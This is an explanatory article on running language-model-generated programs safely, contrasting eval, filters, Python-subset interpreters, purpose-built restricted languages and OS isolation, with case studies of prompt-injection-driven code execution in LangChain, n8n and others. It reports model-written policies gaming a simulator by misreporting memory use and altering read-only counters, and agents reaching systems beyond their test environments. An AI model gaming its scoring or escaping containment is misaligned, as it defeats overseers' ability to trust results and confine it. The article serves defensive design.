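# Restricted languages for AI-generated programs: replacing eval with a checked set of operations

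## What happens when software runs a program written by a model

A restricted language, often called a domain-specific language (DSL), is a small programming language that can express only the operations its designers supplied. Developers build one when their software has to run instructions from a source they cannot trust, such as a visitor who types a formula into a web page or a large language model that writes code on request. The usual alternative is to run the text as code in a full programming language, with the eval function in Python or JavaScript. The choice between the two determines the most harm a bad program can do, before the program is written.

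### From a question to an answer

Take a research tool for share prices. An analyst asks which shares closed furthest above their average of the last twenty days. The tool sends the question to a language model, along with a description of the data it holds, and the model returns one line of text:

```
close / mean(close, 20) - 1
```

The line is a signal, a formula that gives each share a number for each day. So far it is only text that one machine has sent to another. The host program, the application that asked for the text, now has to calculate the numbers. It runs the line over its table of closing prices, sorts the shares by the result and shows the analyst the top of the list.

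*Anatomy of an LLM RCE* (Reiner, 2024) follows a request along the same path through a real product, the calculator in LoLLMs, a hub for using various language models. (RCE stands for remote code execution, which means an outsider running code on someone else's machine.) An instruction at the start of every session lists the functions available to the model. When a question needs arithmetic, the model writes a short structured block with the function's name and the expression to compute. Ordinary Python code searches the model's output for such blocks, looks up the name in a dictionary of functions and calls the matching function. The result goes back to the model, which writes the reply. Because the model only outputs text and conventional software runs the functions, Reiner looked for the weakness in that software.

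The LoLLMs code looked up the function's name in a fixed dictionary, so a name outside the dictionary could not call anything, but it passed the expression to eval, which made almost all of Python available. The developers had removed Python's built-in functions and left only the names from its mathematics module, yet Reiner still got the server to run commands chosen by an outsider. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

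### What evaluated text inherits

Before a computer can run a program, a parser reads the text and builds a syntax tree, with one node for each construct, such as a number, an addition or a function call. Python's eval parses the text, compiles the tree into instructions for the interpreter, runs them and returns the value. It accepts a single expression, which is a piece of text that has a value. The exec function also accepts statements, such as assignments and loops, so it can run complete programs.

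Limiting eval to expressions gives little protection, because an expression can still change the host program's data. A lesson on the teaching site Execute Program shows this with a harmless example. Eval rejects `x = 4` because assignment is a statement, but it accepts `some_list.append(4)`, which adds a fourth number to a three-number list in the host program.

Evaluated text runs inside the host's process. An operating system gives rights to whole processes, so the evaluated text has the same rights as the host's own code. According to MDN, the reference site for web developers, JavaScript's eval runs code "with the privileges of the caller". OpenMV's *Dynamic code*, a guide to Python's equivalents, gives the same warning, and its worst-case example is code that deletes every file on the device.

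The text inherits the price tool's access, so it can open any file the tool can open and use the network if the tool may. The tool probably keeps a password for its price database in memory, and the text can look for it. The text can also reach the tool's other objects, including the price table, the results of earlier programs, and the code that ranks one signal against another. According to Real Python's *eval()*, the text can access every global and local name in scope at the point of the call unless the caller specifies otherwise. A caller can pass in a shorter list of names, but Real Python treats that only as a guard against accidents, since Python's documentation rules it out as a security mechanism.

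Programmers have long known that eval is dangerous. Lippert (2003), in *eval is evil part one*, compared most uses of eval in Microsoft's JScript to swatting a fly with a sledgehammer. He allowed a few exceptions, including building mathematical expressions from user input. That exception no longer looks safe, since it describes the LoLLMs calculator almost exactly. MITRE, which keeps the standard catalogue of software weaknesses, has a separate entry for the problem, *CWE-95*, and calls it "eval injection". Python's documentation still had no warning beside eval or exec in May 2024, as DanielRuf (2024) pointed out in *New GitHub issue #118633 from DanielRuf* after reading an article on code injection caused by generative AI. The change by Ruf, Podoprigora and Zijlstra added a warning that begins, "This function executes arbitrary code."

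### Two ways to compute 2 + 3 * 4

Suppose the model returns the text `2 + 3 * 4`. The host can pass it to eval and get 14. It can also parse the text and stop there, holding a tree that it has not yet run:

```
    +
   / \
  2   *
     / \
    3   4
```

The tree has five nodes, three for the numbers and two for the operations. (Python's parser also wraps the tree in an outer object and stores each operator symbol as a small object of its own, which makes no difference here.) Multiplication sits lower than addition because the parser has already applied the usual order of arithmetic. Python's *ast*, the module of the standard library that deals with syntax trees, builds this structure without executing any of it. A short function can then walk the tree and compute the answer:

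```python
import ast

def evaluate(node):
    if type(node) is ast.Constant and type(node.value) in (int, float):
        return node.value
    if type(node) is ast.BinOp:
        left = evaluate(node.left)
        right = evaluate(node.right)
        if type(node.op) is ast.Add:
            return left + right
        if type(node.op) is ast.Mult:
            return left * right
    raise ValueError("not in this language")

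evaluate(ast.parse("2 + 3 * 4", mode="eval").body)
```

The function starts at the top node, an addition. It calls itself on the left branch and gets 2. It calls itself on the right branch, finds a multiplication, calls itself twice more for 3 and 4, and returns 12. The addition then gives 14, the same answer eval gives.

The two methods behave differently on any other text. With the list example from above, eval makes the host's list grow, while `evaluate` raises an error on its last line because the top node is a function call and the function has no case for calls. It needs no code to identify dangerous calls or recognise lists. The grammar in Python's documentation has 29 kinds of expression and 13 binary operators, and `evaluate` has cases for two of each.

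Two details in those few lines are easy to get wrong. The first is the check on constants. Python uses the same node, Constant, for numbers, text, raw bytes and several other values, so the code has to test which kind of value the node holds. Without the test, someone could multiply a piece of text by a large number, which in Python repeats it that many times. The second is the final line, which rejects every other kind of node. The ast module has a ready-made class for walking trees, in which the programmer writes one method per kind of node. When that class reaches a node with no method, it visits the node's children by default. An evaluator built on it therefore needs to reject all other nodes explicitly, or it will pass over constructs that its author never considered.

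### Where harmful programs come from

Most harmful programs that a model writes will be harmful by accident. For example, an analyst asks for a signal, some prices are missing, and the model's program fills the gaps by writing to the shared price table. The result looks reasonable, but every later program uses the altered prices, and no one gets an error message.

A second source is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that the model reads. The attacker may type them directly into the conversation. In the indirect form, the attacker puts them in a document or email that the application later adds to the model's input, so the user may have no part in the attack. An NVIDIA team that attacks the company's AI systems to find their weaknesses has assessed dozens of applications. It ranks running model-written code through eval or exec, with too little isolation, among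 its most serious recurring findings. According to the team, developers first use these functions to draw plots, then extend them to calculations, database queries and data analysis. Models sometimes refuse to write harmful code, but their refusals are too unreliable to protect a server. In Reiner's test, the model refused two requests and produced the harmful text on the third.

Search is the third source, and it needs no attacker. A price tool might have a model generate thousands of candidate signals, score each one against past returns, keep the best and have the model generate variations on them. If the candidates run in the same process as the scoring code, a candidate can score well either by predicting returns or by changing the returns it is measured against. The loop keeps both kinds, and experimenters have caught AI systems interfering with their own scoring in this way. Gidney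 (2016) described a human version on his blog, in which a web game lets each winner run a little display code, which the game pastes into its program and evaluates. Some players submit text that changes the structure of the surrounding program, so their display runs whether or not they won. Gidney had met the problem while building simulations of a physics game that measured how often visitors' strategies won.

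Treating these cases at the source requires different remedies. Better models make fewer mistakes, filters catch some planted instructions, and a more carefully designed score leaves less to exploit. None of these remedies helps much with the other two cases. A limit on what the program can do when it runs applies to every case, because it does not depend on why the program is harmful.

### The parts of a restricted language

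The signal `close / mean(close, 20) - 1` could be Python, or it could be a program in a small language that has only price columns, whole numbers, arithmetic and a few functions such as `mean`. The terms below describe such a language and the code around it.

| Term | Meaning | Example in the price language |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted language | A language that can express only the operations its designers supplied | A program can average prices and has no way to write "open a file" |
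| Operation | A built-in function of the language, which the designers implement in the host language | `mean(close, 20)` averages the last twenty closing prices |
| Type | The kind of value that an operation accepts or returns | `mean` takes a price column and a whole number, so `mean(20, close)` is an error |
| Pure | Said of a computation whose result depends only on its inputs and which changes nothing else | `mean` returns a new column and leaves the price table as it was |
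| Allowlist | A list of what the host permits; it refuses all else | "Permit `mean`, `+`, `-`, `*`, `/`" |
| Blocklist | A list of what the host refuses; it permits all else | "Refuse `open` and `import`" |
| Checker | The code that accepts or rejects a program before any of it runs | It rejects `median(close, 20)` if the designers supplied no `median` |
| Evaluator | The code that walks an accepted tree and computes the result | `evaluate`, above, for a language of two operations |
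| Trusted code | The code whose errors can break the safety guarantee: parser, checker, evaluator and operations | A `mean` that sorts the shared table in place breaks purity for every program |

A restricted language is meant to keep the model's program out of the trusted code, but the functions its designers wrote to carry out each operation are trusted. They run with the full rights of the host process, just as text passed to eval would, so the restriction holds only as long as each operation does what its designers intended and nothing more.

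An item missing from an allowlist makes a legitimate program fail, so an analyst complains and a developer adds it, whereas an item missing from a blocklist goes unnoticed until someone uses it. Batchelder (2012), in *Eval really is dangerous*, examined several attempts to make Python's eval safe by removing the dangerous parts and called the approach "a losing battle", since a single omission is enough to defeat it. New versions of the host language can also add features that an existing blocklist doesn't cover. Python 3.14, for example, added template strings, a new kind of expression. The `evaluate` function refuses them because they are not on its allowlist, but a blocklist from the year before lets them through. The catalogue entry for eval injection, in CIRCL's copy of *CWE-95*, advises developers to avoid eval if possible and to accept only input that strictly conforms to a list of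 what is acceptable.

### Fewer behaviours to defend

The attack surface of a system is the set of behaviours that an attacker can reach. Under eval, the price tool's attack surface includes everything its process may do. Under `evaluate`, it is limited to addition, multiplication, an error message and whatever can go wrong in the parser that first reads the text. The case for restricted languages rests on the claim that fewer reachable behaviours leave less to defend. A reviewer can account for each of a dozen lines, but nobody can do that for Python and all its libraries. NVIDIA's team also recommends a restricted approach, in which the host program maps the model's output onto a predefined set of permitted functions. The team bases this advice on its findings from assessments and offers no comparison of otherwise similar systems with and without such a restriction.

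The number of behaviours is also a crude measure of risk. Asteval, a Python package that evaluates a large subset of Python by walking the syntax tree, exists because its makers found eval "pretty scary". It drops imports, classes and much else, but by default it supplies a function for opening files. A program in the restricted language can use that function to read whatever the host process can read. For a tool with passwords on disk, that one function adds more risk than any number of arithmetic functions. Asteval's makers point this out, suggest removing the function where it matters, and claim only that their package is safer than eval.

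Python has an even narrower function, `literal_eval`, which accepts written-out values such as numbers, text and lists, and cannot look up a name or call anything. The documentation used to describe it as safe, but now says that description was misleading and advises against using the function on untrusted data, because a fairly small input can exhaust memory or the interpreter's stack and crash the process. Even in a language with no operations, a program can still use too much time or memory.

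## Choosing what will execute the program

The price tool has received `close / mean(close, 20) - 1`, and its builders have to choose one of five ways to execute it. Each option prevents a harmful program from doing damage as long as a particular assumption holds.

| Option | What happens to the line | The assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Eval on model output | Python runs it with all the rights of the price tool | The model never writes a harmful program |
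| Eval behind a filter | A filter looks for forbidden text or constructs, and Python runs whatever passes | The filter's authors foresaw every harmful construct |
| Interpreter for a subset of Python | Separate code walks the syntax tree and supports part of Python, often including Python's own objects | The interpreter is correct, and no object within the program's reach leads back to the host |
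| Purpose-built restricted language | A checker accepts only listed operations, and an evaluator computes them | The parser, checker, evaluator and operations are correct |
| Operating-system isolation | Python runs it in a separate process, container or virtual machine with few rights | The boundary holds, and nothing inside it is worth stealing or damaging |

Builders can combine these, and isolation goes with any of the other four.

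### Eval on model output

Many early applications took the first option. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, looked for it in 11 frameworks (libraries that connect a language model to the rest of an application), including LangChain and LlamaIndex. The researchers' tool, LLMSmith, starts from the functions in a framework's source code that run code, such as exec and eval, and traces their callers back until it reaches a function that application developers call directly.

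LLMSmith found 51 such paths. The researchers checked them by hand and could run arbitrary code through 44. They counted 20 vulnerabilities, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one let a program read and write files it should not have had access to. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20.

A flaw in a framework matters only if a product exposes it, so the researchers also collected 51 web applications that the flaws might affect, 24 with public source code and 27 without. Language models sometimes make up an answer and present it as the result of a calculation they ran, so the researchers asked each application for results that a model cannot produce unaided, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length code that a program computes from the text). Twenty applications answered at least two of three such questions correctly and had therefore probably run code. Sixteen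 let the researchers run their own commands on the server, and 14 of those let them take lasting control of it. One more allowed tampering with its database queries, for a total of 17 vulnerable applications.

These figures describe software from 2023 and early 2024. The sample contains only applications that looked vulnerable, so 17 in 51 is not an estimate of the rate for AI products in general. Of the 34 applications where the attack failed, thirteen did not work properly, ten could not run code at all, three restricted what users could type, and six resisted for other or unknown reasons. Only two were protected by the way they ran the code. Both sent the model's program to the user's browser and ran it there with Pyodide, a version of Python for browsers, so it never reached the server.

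Some frameworks had accidental protection. PandasAI, which answers questions about tables of data, wraps each question in a long set of instructions before sending it to the model, and these instructions often kept the model from following a short malicious request. Liu and colleagues got past this protection by rephrasing the request. A developer who passes model output straight to eval is relying on similar accidents for protection.

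### Eval behind a filter

LangChain's maths chain did the same job as the LoLLMs calculator. Up to version 0.0.131, it ran the model's output with Python's exec. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) is the flaw's official entry in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw a number. One early patch relied on eval, which stopped only some of the attacks in the original bug report. Consumer Reports' *Who’s Verifying the Verifier* recounts that the security firm Include Security later reviewed the code for a consumer organisation and called that patch "almost as bad as the initial problem".

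LangChain then passed the expressions to numexpr, a library for fast arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, as LangChain's *Migrating from LLMMathChain* describes. Numexpr called eval on the text it received, although its language looked restricted, offering operators, numbers, names and a list of mathematical functions. In September 2023 a second advisory, GitLab's *CVE-2023-39631* (2023), described arbitrary code execution in LangChain 0.0.245 through numexpr's evaluate function. LangChain responded by making numexpr an optional dependency in version 0.0.308.

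The maintainers of numexpr had meanwhile noticed that many projects were using it to read input from users. According to NumExpr's *Release Notes*, version 2.8.5 added a text pattern that rejects double underscores, colons, semicolons and nearly all attribute access. (An attribute is a value or function attached to an object, which Python code accesses with a dot.) The pattern also rejected harmless input, such as numbers in scientific notation and names that pandas, a widely used library for tables of data, generates internally. Version 2.8.6, which McLeod (2023) announced in *ANN* on 12 September 2023, relaxed the pattern and added a setting to turn it off. Version 2.8.7 relaxed it again. The notes for later versions, up to 2.13, mention no replacement for eval.

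LangChain has since deprecated the maths chain and plans to remove it in version 2.0.0. Its reference page, LangChain's *LLMMathChain*, includes a replacement calculator for developers to copy. That calculator also passes the model's expression to numexpr, with an empty dictionary of global names and two constants, pi and e. Python's documentation says an empty dictionary is not a security mechanism, so security depends on the text pattern. Three years after the first advisory, the design is still eval behind a filter, but someone reading only the calculator's code would not see that.

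A filter can also inspect the syntax tree, which improves on matching text because parsing distinguishes function calls from words inside a quotation. Another LangChain component, PALChain, used a model to write a short Python program for a maths question, parsed the program, and searched the tree for import statements and calls to any of four named functions. If it found none, it ran the program. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in September 2023 that the check was easy to bypass. Python has a built-in function with the same effect as an import statement, and it was not one of the four. LangChain put a warning on the package's page a day after the report and later lengthened the list.

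A third LangChain component, which answered questions about tables, had a function called "sanitize" that only removed spaces, backticks and the word "python" from the edges of the model's program. The developers discussed several real remedies, including a restricted version of Python, a container, and WebAssembly (a compact code format that browsers and other hosts run in a confined space). A bot closed those discussions as housekeeping before anyone had chosen one. The developers eventually announced that they were deprecating the component, but they moved its code to an experimental package, where it still worked as before. Two vulnerability databases listed the flaw as fixed, but the published demonstration still succeeded when Include Security ran it against the latest version at the time. Consumer Reports then asked whether it needed a Python interpreter at all, and began trying other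 designs. A reviewer who finds "fixed in version X" in a database should check what the fix changed.

PandasAI may have dropped its filter on generated programs and gone back to plain exec. In 2023 the filter limited which keywords and functions a program could use, and Liu and colleagues credited the developers with better security awareness than most. They still found two ways to run arbitrary code and one to read and write files. *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* (Eric-b, 2026) reports that version 3.0 removed the checks on the syntax tree during a redesign around Docker, a common system for running containers, but that the developers never made the container the default. A developer who installs the library and changes no settings would therefore run the model's Python with every built-in function available. VulDB, a vulnerability database, accepted the report on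 27 March 2026, but the report is one outsider's reading of the source code, and VulDB's acceptance does not mean that PandasAI's developers have confirmed it. Users can check whether their own configuration sets a sandbox.

### Why filters over a general language fail

Most of the filters above were thin, and a better team might be expected to write a better one. The team behind n8n did. n8n is a platform on which businesses connect their applications to one another, and its users can write small JavaScript expressions to pick out or reshape data along the way. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Weird Machine Compositors*, describe how it handled them. (Both work for Pillar Security, a company with a commercial interest in the security of AI systems.)

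n8n parses each expression into a syntax tree. A rewriter then visits every name in the tree and replaces it with a lookup in a table that n8n controls, so that a name belonging to the host process finds nothing. Next, n8n compiles the rewritten tree into a JavaScript function and runs it, with further checks at run time. To decide how to replace a name, the rewriter looks at the kind of node directly above it, such as an addition or a function call. It has instructions for 25 kinds. The standard description of JavaScript's syntax trees has 72. When the node above a name belongs to one of the other 47, the rewriter leaves the name as it is.

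`evaluate` ends by raising an error, but the rewriter's last line lets the program continue. Its developers had some reason to think that line would never run, because they wrote the rewriter in TypeScript, whose compiler can warn when a list of cases is incomplete. However, the type definitions they used omitted the kind of node that later caused trouble, so the compiler gave no warning.

Cohen and Fogel reported a first way past the defences on 21 December 2025, and n8n released a patch two days later. They reported a second on 24 December. In January 2026 n8n released version 2.4.0 with nine security fixes, and the software company JFrog published two more flaws its researchers had found. On 7 February Cohen and Fogel found an expression that got past all nine fixes. The fixes were run-time checks, but the failure happened earlier, in the rewriter, at one of the 47 kinds of node it did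 not handle. n8n patched this on 25 February, along with an unrelated flaw in which it evaluated the same text twice. According to Cohen and Fogel, every patch was correct and n8n answered every report within two days.

The figure of 47 unhandled kinds of node overstates the danger somewhat. Many of them cannot hold a name in a position where it would do harm, and Cohen and Fogel rate 31 as low severity. They have confirmed one as exploitable, but nobody knows how many are, which is what matters to a defender. Because an attacker needs only one, the defender has to examine all 47, then do it again when JavaScript gains new syntax. Language models have made the attacker's work faster. Cohen and Fogel used one to write test expressions for each kind of node and estimate that covering all 47 takes hours.

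They see the same pattern in two older systems. Java's SecurityManager checked permissions while a program ran, and Oracle deprecated it in Java 17 after years of researchers finding escapes and engineers patching them. vm2 was the most popular package for confining JavaScript on servers. Its maintainers deprecated it in 2023 after repeated escapes, it returned in 2026, and another escape followed the same year. vm2 is the closer comparison because the SecurityManager guarded actions such as opening a file and did not filter syntax, so its retirement is weaker evidence about lists of constructs. Still, both the SecurityManager and n8n's rewriter relied on engineers to keep a set of checks complete for a large general language.

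Cohen and Fogel's three rounds of findings against one product cannot prove that the approach is "unfixable", though they call the findings a proof. Their argument about language growth is stronger, since new syntax, such as Python's template strings, can slip past any existing blocklist. But that argument applies only to filters that allow whatever they do not recognise. If n8n's rewriter had rejected every kind of syntax node it did not recognise, new syntax would have caused errors, not security holes.

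They recommend a change of this kind themselves, advising developers to allow only the node kinds that the product needs. This allowlist is also a check on the syntax tree, so it is in tension with their broader claim that no such check can serve as a security boundary. They deal with this by treating isolation as the minimum and the allowlist as a second layer, because an attacker may still find a harmful combination of permitted nodes.

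The n8n flaws give a rough test of the allowlist. If the rewriter had accepted only its 25 kinds of node, it would have refused the expressions behind the first December report, the February report and one of JFrog's two, since each used a kind outside the list. Users would have lost some ordinary JavaScript, including the usual way to write a short function inside an expression. The allowlist would probably still have let through the decisive step in the 24 December report, which was a function call, because function calls are among the 25 kinds. The fault there lay in which function the program could call, so a list of permitted grammar also needs a list of permitted functions and values. That second list is hard to write for JavaScript because almost every value in the language has functions of its own.

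### Interpreters for part of a familiar language

An interpreter for a subset of Python walks the tree itself, as `evaluate` does, instead of passing the program to Python's eval. Unlike `evaluate`, it supports enough of the language that a model can write more or less what it would have written anyway. Examples include Asteval and two interpreters intended for programs from language models: the local executor in smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building AI agents, and Monty, from the company Pydantic.

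Such an interpreter refuses unfamiliar syntax by default, which removes the weakness in n8n's rewriter. The remaining danger comes from the values it handles. If a program's lists are real Python lists and its tables are real arrays from NumPy (the usual Python library for numerical work), some of their attributes lead to parts of the host that the interpreter's developers never meant to expose. The developers respond by filtering attributes, which reintroduces a blocklist inside the interpreter.

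Asteval failed this way. *Security controls bypass or absence In asteval*, an entry in the security vendor Fluid Attacks' database, reports that an expression could read and write the host process's raw memory under asteval's default settings. The expression didn't need an import statement, any of Python's specially named attributes or a call to eval. It used NumPy, which asteval makes available by default where it is installed. A program that can write anywhere in the host's memory can do anything the host can, so this flaw was far worse than the file-opening function that asteval's makers warn about.

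Simpleeval, a smaller Python package for evaluating expressions, also had a critical flaw in 2026, which affected every version before 1.0.5. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32640* rates its severity 9.8 out of 10 and classes it as code injection combined with poor control over changes to an object's attributes. The weakness seems to have been in the objects here too.

A builder can learn a lot about an interpreter of this kind by checking which host objects a program can hold and which attributes and methods it can reach from them. The list may be short if the interpreter copies data into its own simple values, but if it passes NumPy arrays directly to the program, someone also has to review NumPy.

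### A purpose-built restricted language

The price language has no dot operator, so a program cannot read the attributes of its columns, even though these may well be NumPy arrays inside the evaluator. The language therefore does not have the flaw found in asteval.

The trusted code still has to be correct. Numexpr supports a language about as narrow as the price language, but the library had a weakness in how it parsed its input. A builder who adopts an existing expression library should check how it parses input before looking at its list of functions.

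An allowlist does not protect against an error in the code behind it, as developers of AI applications learned from expr-eval, a library meant to evaluate expressions safely. LangChain's JavaScript edition depended on expr-eval, and a flaw recorded in 2025, CVE-2025-12735, broke the library's protection and spread through LangChain to thousands of AI applications, according to Cohen and Fogel. They classify expr-eval as an allowlist evaluator, the design they recommend elsewhere in the same paper. The library's popularity increased the harm, because thousands of developers trusted one evaluator whose code few of them had probably read.

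So calling a language restricted is little evidence that it is safe. A reviewer has to check that the parser runs no code, that the checker rejects anything it does not recognise, that programs hold only simple values, and that each operation is harmless for every input. This takes perhaps a day or two for a dozen operations on price columns, but it can become impossible if the language allows libraries. In LlamaIndex, a fix failed because programs could still reach what they needed through a third-party library.

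The main drawback of a restricted language is that it limits what programs can do. If an analyst asks for a signal based on the text of company reports, the price language cannot express it, however the model is prompted. The designers can add an operation when such requests are rare and similar. If every request needs a new operation, they will end up rebuilding Python one function at a time, with less testing than Python has had.

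### Operating-system isolation

Isolation lets a program use all of Python and relies on the operating system to limit what the process running it can reach. This suits tasks that restricted languages handle badly, such as drawing unusual charts, converting files or trying out a new library.

There is good evidence that isolating generated code helps. LLMSmith traced two paths to code-running functions in Auto-GPT, an early program for autonomous agents, but the researchers counted no vulnerabilities there because Auto-GPT ran each piece of generated code in its own Docker container. The two applications that ran code in the browser were safe for much the same reason, since a harmful program running there could not harm the server.

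Cohen and Fogel argue that the kernel, the core of the operating system, makes a better boundary than a language because it changes slowly and engineers have been hardening it for decades, while JavaScript's syntax keeps growing. They call isolation the minimum for any system that evaluates users' expressions, yet they found no major automation platform that had isolated its expression evaluator from the host at the process level. Two years earlier, Liu and colleagues thought conventional sandboxes too bulky for lightweight applications and noted that Auto-GPT lost considerable efficiency by starting a container for every piece of code. With Pyodide, the browser may first have to download a whole Python interpreter, and many libraries do not work in it. For a search that scores thousands of candidate signals, a container for each would be wasteful. A single isolated worker process that evaluates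 them in batches has much less overhead, though candidates in the same batch can interfere with one another unless the language prevents it.

Isolation can also fail, usually because of how people set it up. An older flaw in Auto-GPT let generated code alter the file that configured its own container. Zapier, a competitor of n8n, runs its customers' code on a separate Amazon service, but at first everyone in an account shared one environment. In 2022 a researcher showed that one user could reach the work of others, and Zapier fixed this by giving each user a separate environment. Cohen and Fogel count the episode in favour of isolation because the barrier between the code and Zapier's own systems held. That is fair, although users' work was still exposed to others in their account. In 2026, AI agents reached systems outside the environments where their developers were testing them.

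n8n encrypted its customers' passwords and access keys with a single key, which the process that evaluated expressions could read, so an escape from the expression language exposed all of them. Retool, which makes tools for building internal business software, disclosed in July 2025 that it had the same arrangement. Cohen and Fogel recommend keeping decrypted secrets out of the process that runs expressions. In the price tool, one process uses the database password to fetch prices and sends a copy of them to a second process. The second process never holds the password and returns a column of numbers.

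Even a perfect container doesn't solve all of the price tool's problems. A Python program inside it can return different numbers from the same prices on different days. It can also use any price it receives, including prices from after the date it is supposed to be predicting, and the container cannot detect this error. A restricted language can prevent both problems because its designers decide what every operation computes.

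### When to use both

A restricted language limits what a program can express, and isolation limits the damage if the trusted code has an error. Isolation adds the most protection when the two layers fail for different reasons. For example, a mistake in `mean` does not weaken the kernel, and a badly configured container does not add a file function to the price language. Isolation adds little if both layers depend on the same setting or if the isolated process holds the database password.

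The choice depends mainly on how general the programs have to be, who can influence them, and what the process running them can access. The table below omits plain eval and eval behind a filter because neither is suitable for model output in any of these situations.

| Situation | Use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas over fixed data, written at the request of a few colleagues, in a process with no secrets | Restricted language; isolation optional | The likely failure is a crash or a wrong number, and a restart costs little |
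| The same formulas, but outsiders can influence the model's input | Both | Someone may go looking for errors in the trusted code |
| The same formulas, in a process that holds passwords or other people's data | Both, with the secrets in a different process | One error would expose everything the process can read |
| A search that generates and scores thousands of candidates | Both, with the scoring code outside the isolated worker | The search keeps any candidate that scores well, including one that exploits an error |
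| A third-party evaluator, or operations that call large numerical libraries | Both, at least until someone has reviewed the code | Numexpr, asteval and expr-eval all failed inside code that their users had taken on trust |
| Varied tasks that need general Python | Isolation, with no network by default and a separate environment for each user | A restricted language cannot express the work |
| General Python for most tasks, with one step that has to be reproducible or free of future data | Isolation for the general code; both for that step | Isolation does not control how a program computes its answer |

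## Choosing the operations and their types

A restricted language protects the host only from what its programs cannot express, so the choice of operations largely determines how safe the language is and how useful. The price tool's builders can make that choice in four steps:

1. List the decisions that the model has to make, and leave everything else out of the language.
2. Keep state and side effects in trusted code. State is whatever software remembers from one run to the next, and a side effect is any change that a program makes outside itself.
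3. Write one signature for each operation, giving the type of every argument and of the result.
4. Work out the worst that any arguments matching the signature could do, and narrow the operation until that worst case is acceptable.

For the price tool, the first list has one entry, because the model decides only which formula to compute. Ordinary code can fetch the prices, choose the dates, rank the shares and score the signals, so the language doesn't need to express those steps. In other applications, it is harder to tell which decisions the model should make.

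### Too much freedom and too little

*VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) gave a language model different amounts of freedom on the same task, writing eviction policies for a cache. A cache keeps copies of data in fast storage, and when it is full, an eviction policy determines what to discard. The simplest policy, first in, first out (FIFO), discards whatever has been there longest. The researchers wanted to automate writing these policies because no policy suits every cache. They ran 17 existing policies on 106 recorded workloads, and none was the best on even half.

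The researchers began by letting Claude Opus 4.5 edit the code of a cache simulator without restriction. In one version, an evolutionary search ran for fifty rounds, in which the model proposed policies, received their scores and refined the better ones. Each policy had to report how much memory it used per cached object. Several policies, including the highest-scoring one, reported 16 bytes but used up to 40. The simulator uses the reported figure to check whether another object will fit, so these policies got a bigger cache than the rules allowed, which raised their scores. After the researchers corrected the figures by hand, the best policy improved on FIFO by 1.2% to 13.66%.

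In the other version, a coding agent that could inspect the whole simulator wrote ten policies independently. Four of them changed internal counters that a policy may only read. One freed the same memory twice, an error that can crash a program or corrupt its data. That policy passed the tests because they used only one of the simulator's two ways of removing an object. The best of the ten improved on FIFO by 0.2% to 23%.

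Dwivedula and colleagues then tried the other extreme, in which an existing policy picked eight candidates for eviction and the model's function only chose among them, using their sizes, access counts and timestamps. The function had no contact with the simulator, so it could not misreport memory or alter a counter, and the researchers also found no memory errors. But most of the improvement disappeared. When the eight came from a standard policy that discards the least recently used object, the evolved version beat FIFO by 0.05% to 7.76%, while the standard policy alone beat it by 0.04% to 7.53%. When FIFO supplied the eight, the gain was at most 0.19%.

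### Vulcan and Anvil

Their system, Vulcan, lies between these extremes. Developers control everything that touches the surrounding system: when a policy runs, which raw measurements it can use, and the code that carries out its decisions. The model writes a function that fits one of two interfaces. A Value function computes one number from the current measurements, such as how much data a network connection should have in transit. A Rank function scores each candidate, and trusted code then sorts the candidates and acts on the order. Cache eviction uses Rank and removes the object with the lowest score.

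These functions are stateless, meaning they keep no data between calls. A stateless function cannot compute a moving average on its own, because that needs past values, and many good policies depend on moving averages and similar statistics. Vulcan supplies these statistics through listeners, trusted components that the model can attach to any raw measurement. A listener records the measurement as it changes and computes statistics such as its average over the last hundred readings or its 90th percentile. The model chooses the listeners and combines their outputs, but never writes code to maintain the history. Developers have to review each listener only once and can then reuse it for other tasks.

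The model writes its functions in Anvil, a small language that resembles C++. Anvil has single numbers, arithmetic, conditions, loops with a fixed limit and built-in mathematical functions. It leaves out the features that cause three kinds of failure.

| Anvil leaves out | Failure that this prevents |
|---|---|
| Pointers (stored memory addresses) and arrays | Reading or writing memory that the program should not touch |
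| Heap allocation (requesting more memory during a run) and persistent state | Memory use that grows without limit |
| Recursion (a function calling itself) and unbounded loops | A program that never finishes |

Anvil's compiler rejects any program that uses a feature Anvil lacks and translates all other programs into C in under a second. The resulting policies run as fast as ordinary C code because they don't use an interpreter.

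Anvil programs can call external functions in C or C++, which is how they query listeners. The compiler has access only to an external function's name and the types of its arguments and result, not its code, so an Anvil program has the three properties in the table only if every external function linked to it has them too. Each function that a developer makes available this way adds to the trusted code. Vulcan's library is about 3,500 lines of C++, roughly 1,000 of them for listeners, and the compiler is about 3,500 more. That is a lot to review, although the amount stays the same however many policies the model writes. The guarantee also covers only memory and termination, so a valid Anvil policy can still discard the wrong objects or spend too long in a loop that eventually ends.

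Restricting the model did not reduce performance much, and in one case performance improved. Cloud companies rent out spare machines cheaply but can take them back at any time. A scheduler for a job with a deadline has to decide at each step whether to use a cheap machine, pay for a reliable one or wait. Over 21,600 simulated cases, Vulcan's scheduler saved 1.7 times as much money as one found by unrestricted search, also limited to 100 rounds, and 4.9 times as much as the best human-designed scheduler. In a harder version, where the scheduler could also move the job between regions, Vulcan saved about 7% less than unrestricted search. The interfaces may account for some of that loss. A Value function decides whether to move and a Rank function then picks the destination, so the scheduler cannot decide to move because a particular region looks attractive. Dwivedula and colleagues acknowledge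 this limit but do not say how much it affected savings.

Their test without listeners suggests that Vulcan did better in the simpler task because of its well-chosen operations, rather than because it had a smaller space to search, as they propose. The full system saved about 2.6 times as much as the version without listeners, whose functions could see only the latest measurements. Unrestricted search fell between the two: the full system saved about 1.7 times as much, and the version without listeners saved roughly a third less. So the restriction alone made the results worse, and the well-chosen operations more than made up for it. Removing the listeners changed the cache eviction results by less than one percentage point, perhaps because eviction policies run so often that elaborate statistics take too long. The paper reports no repeated searches for the scheduling results, so luck may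 also explain part of the 1.7 and 7% figures.

To prepare Vulcan for each task, developers exposed between 3 and 11 raw measurements and wrote a template of 62 to 104 lines. They reused the 74-line cache-eviction template for all 32 combinations of workload and cache settings they tested. Vulcan's policies beat all nine established alternatives in two of the 32 combinations and ranked in the top three in 13.

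### The price language in full

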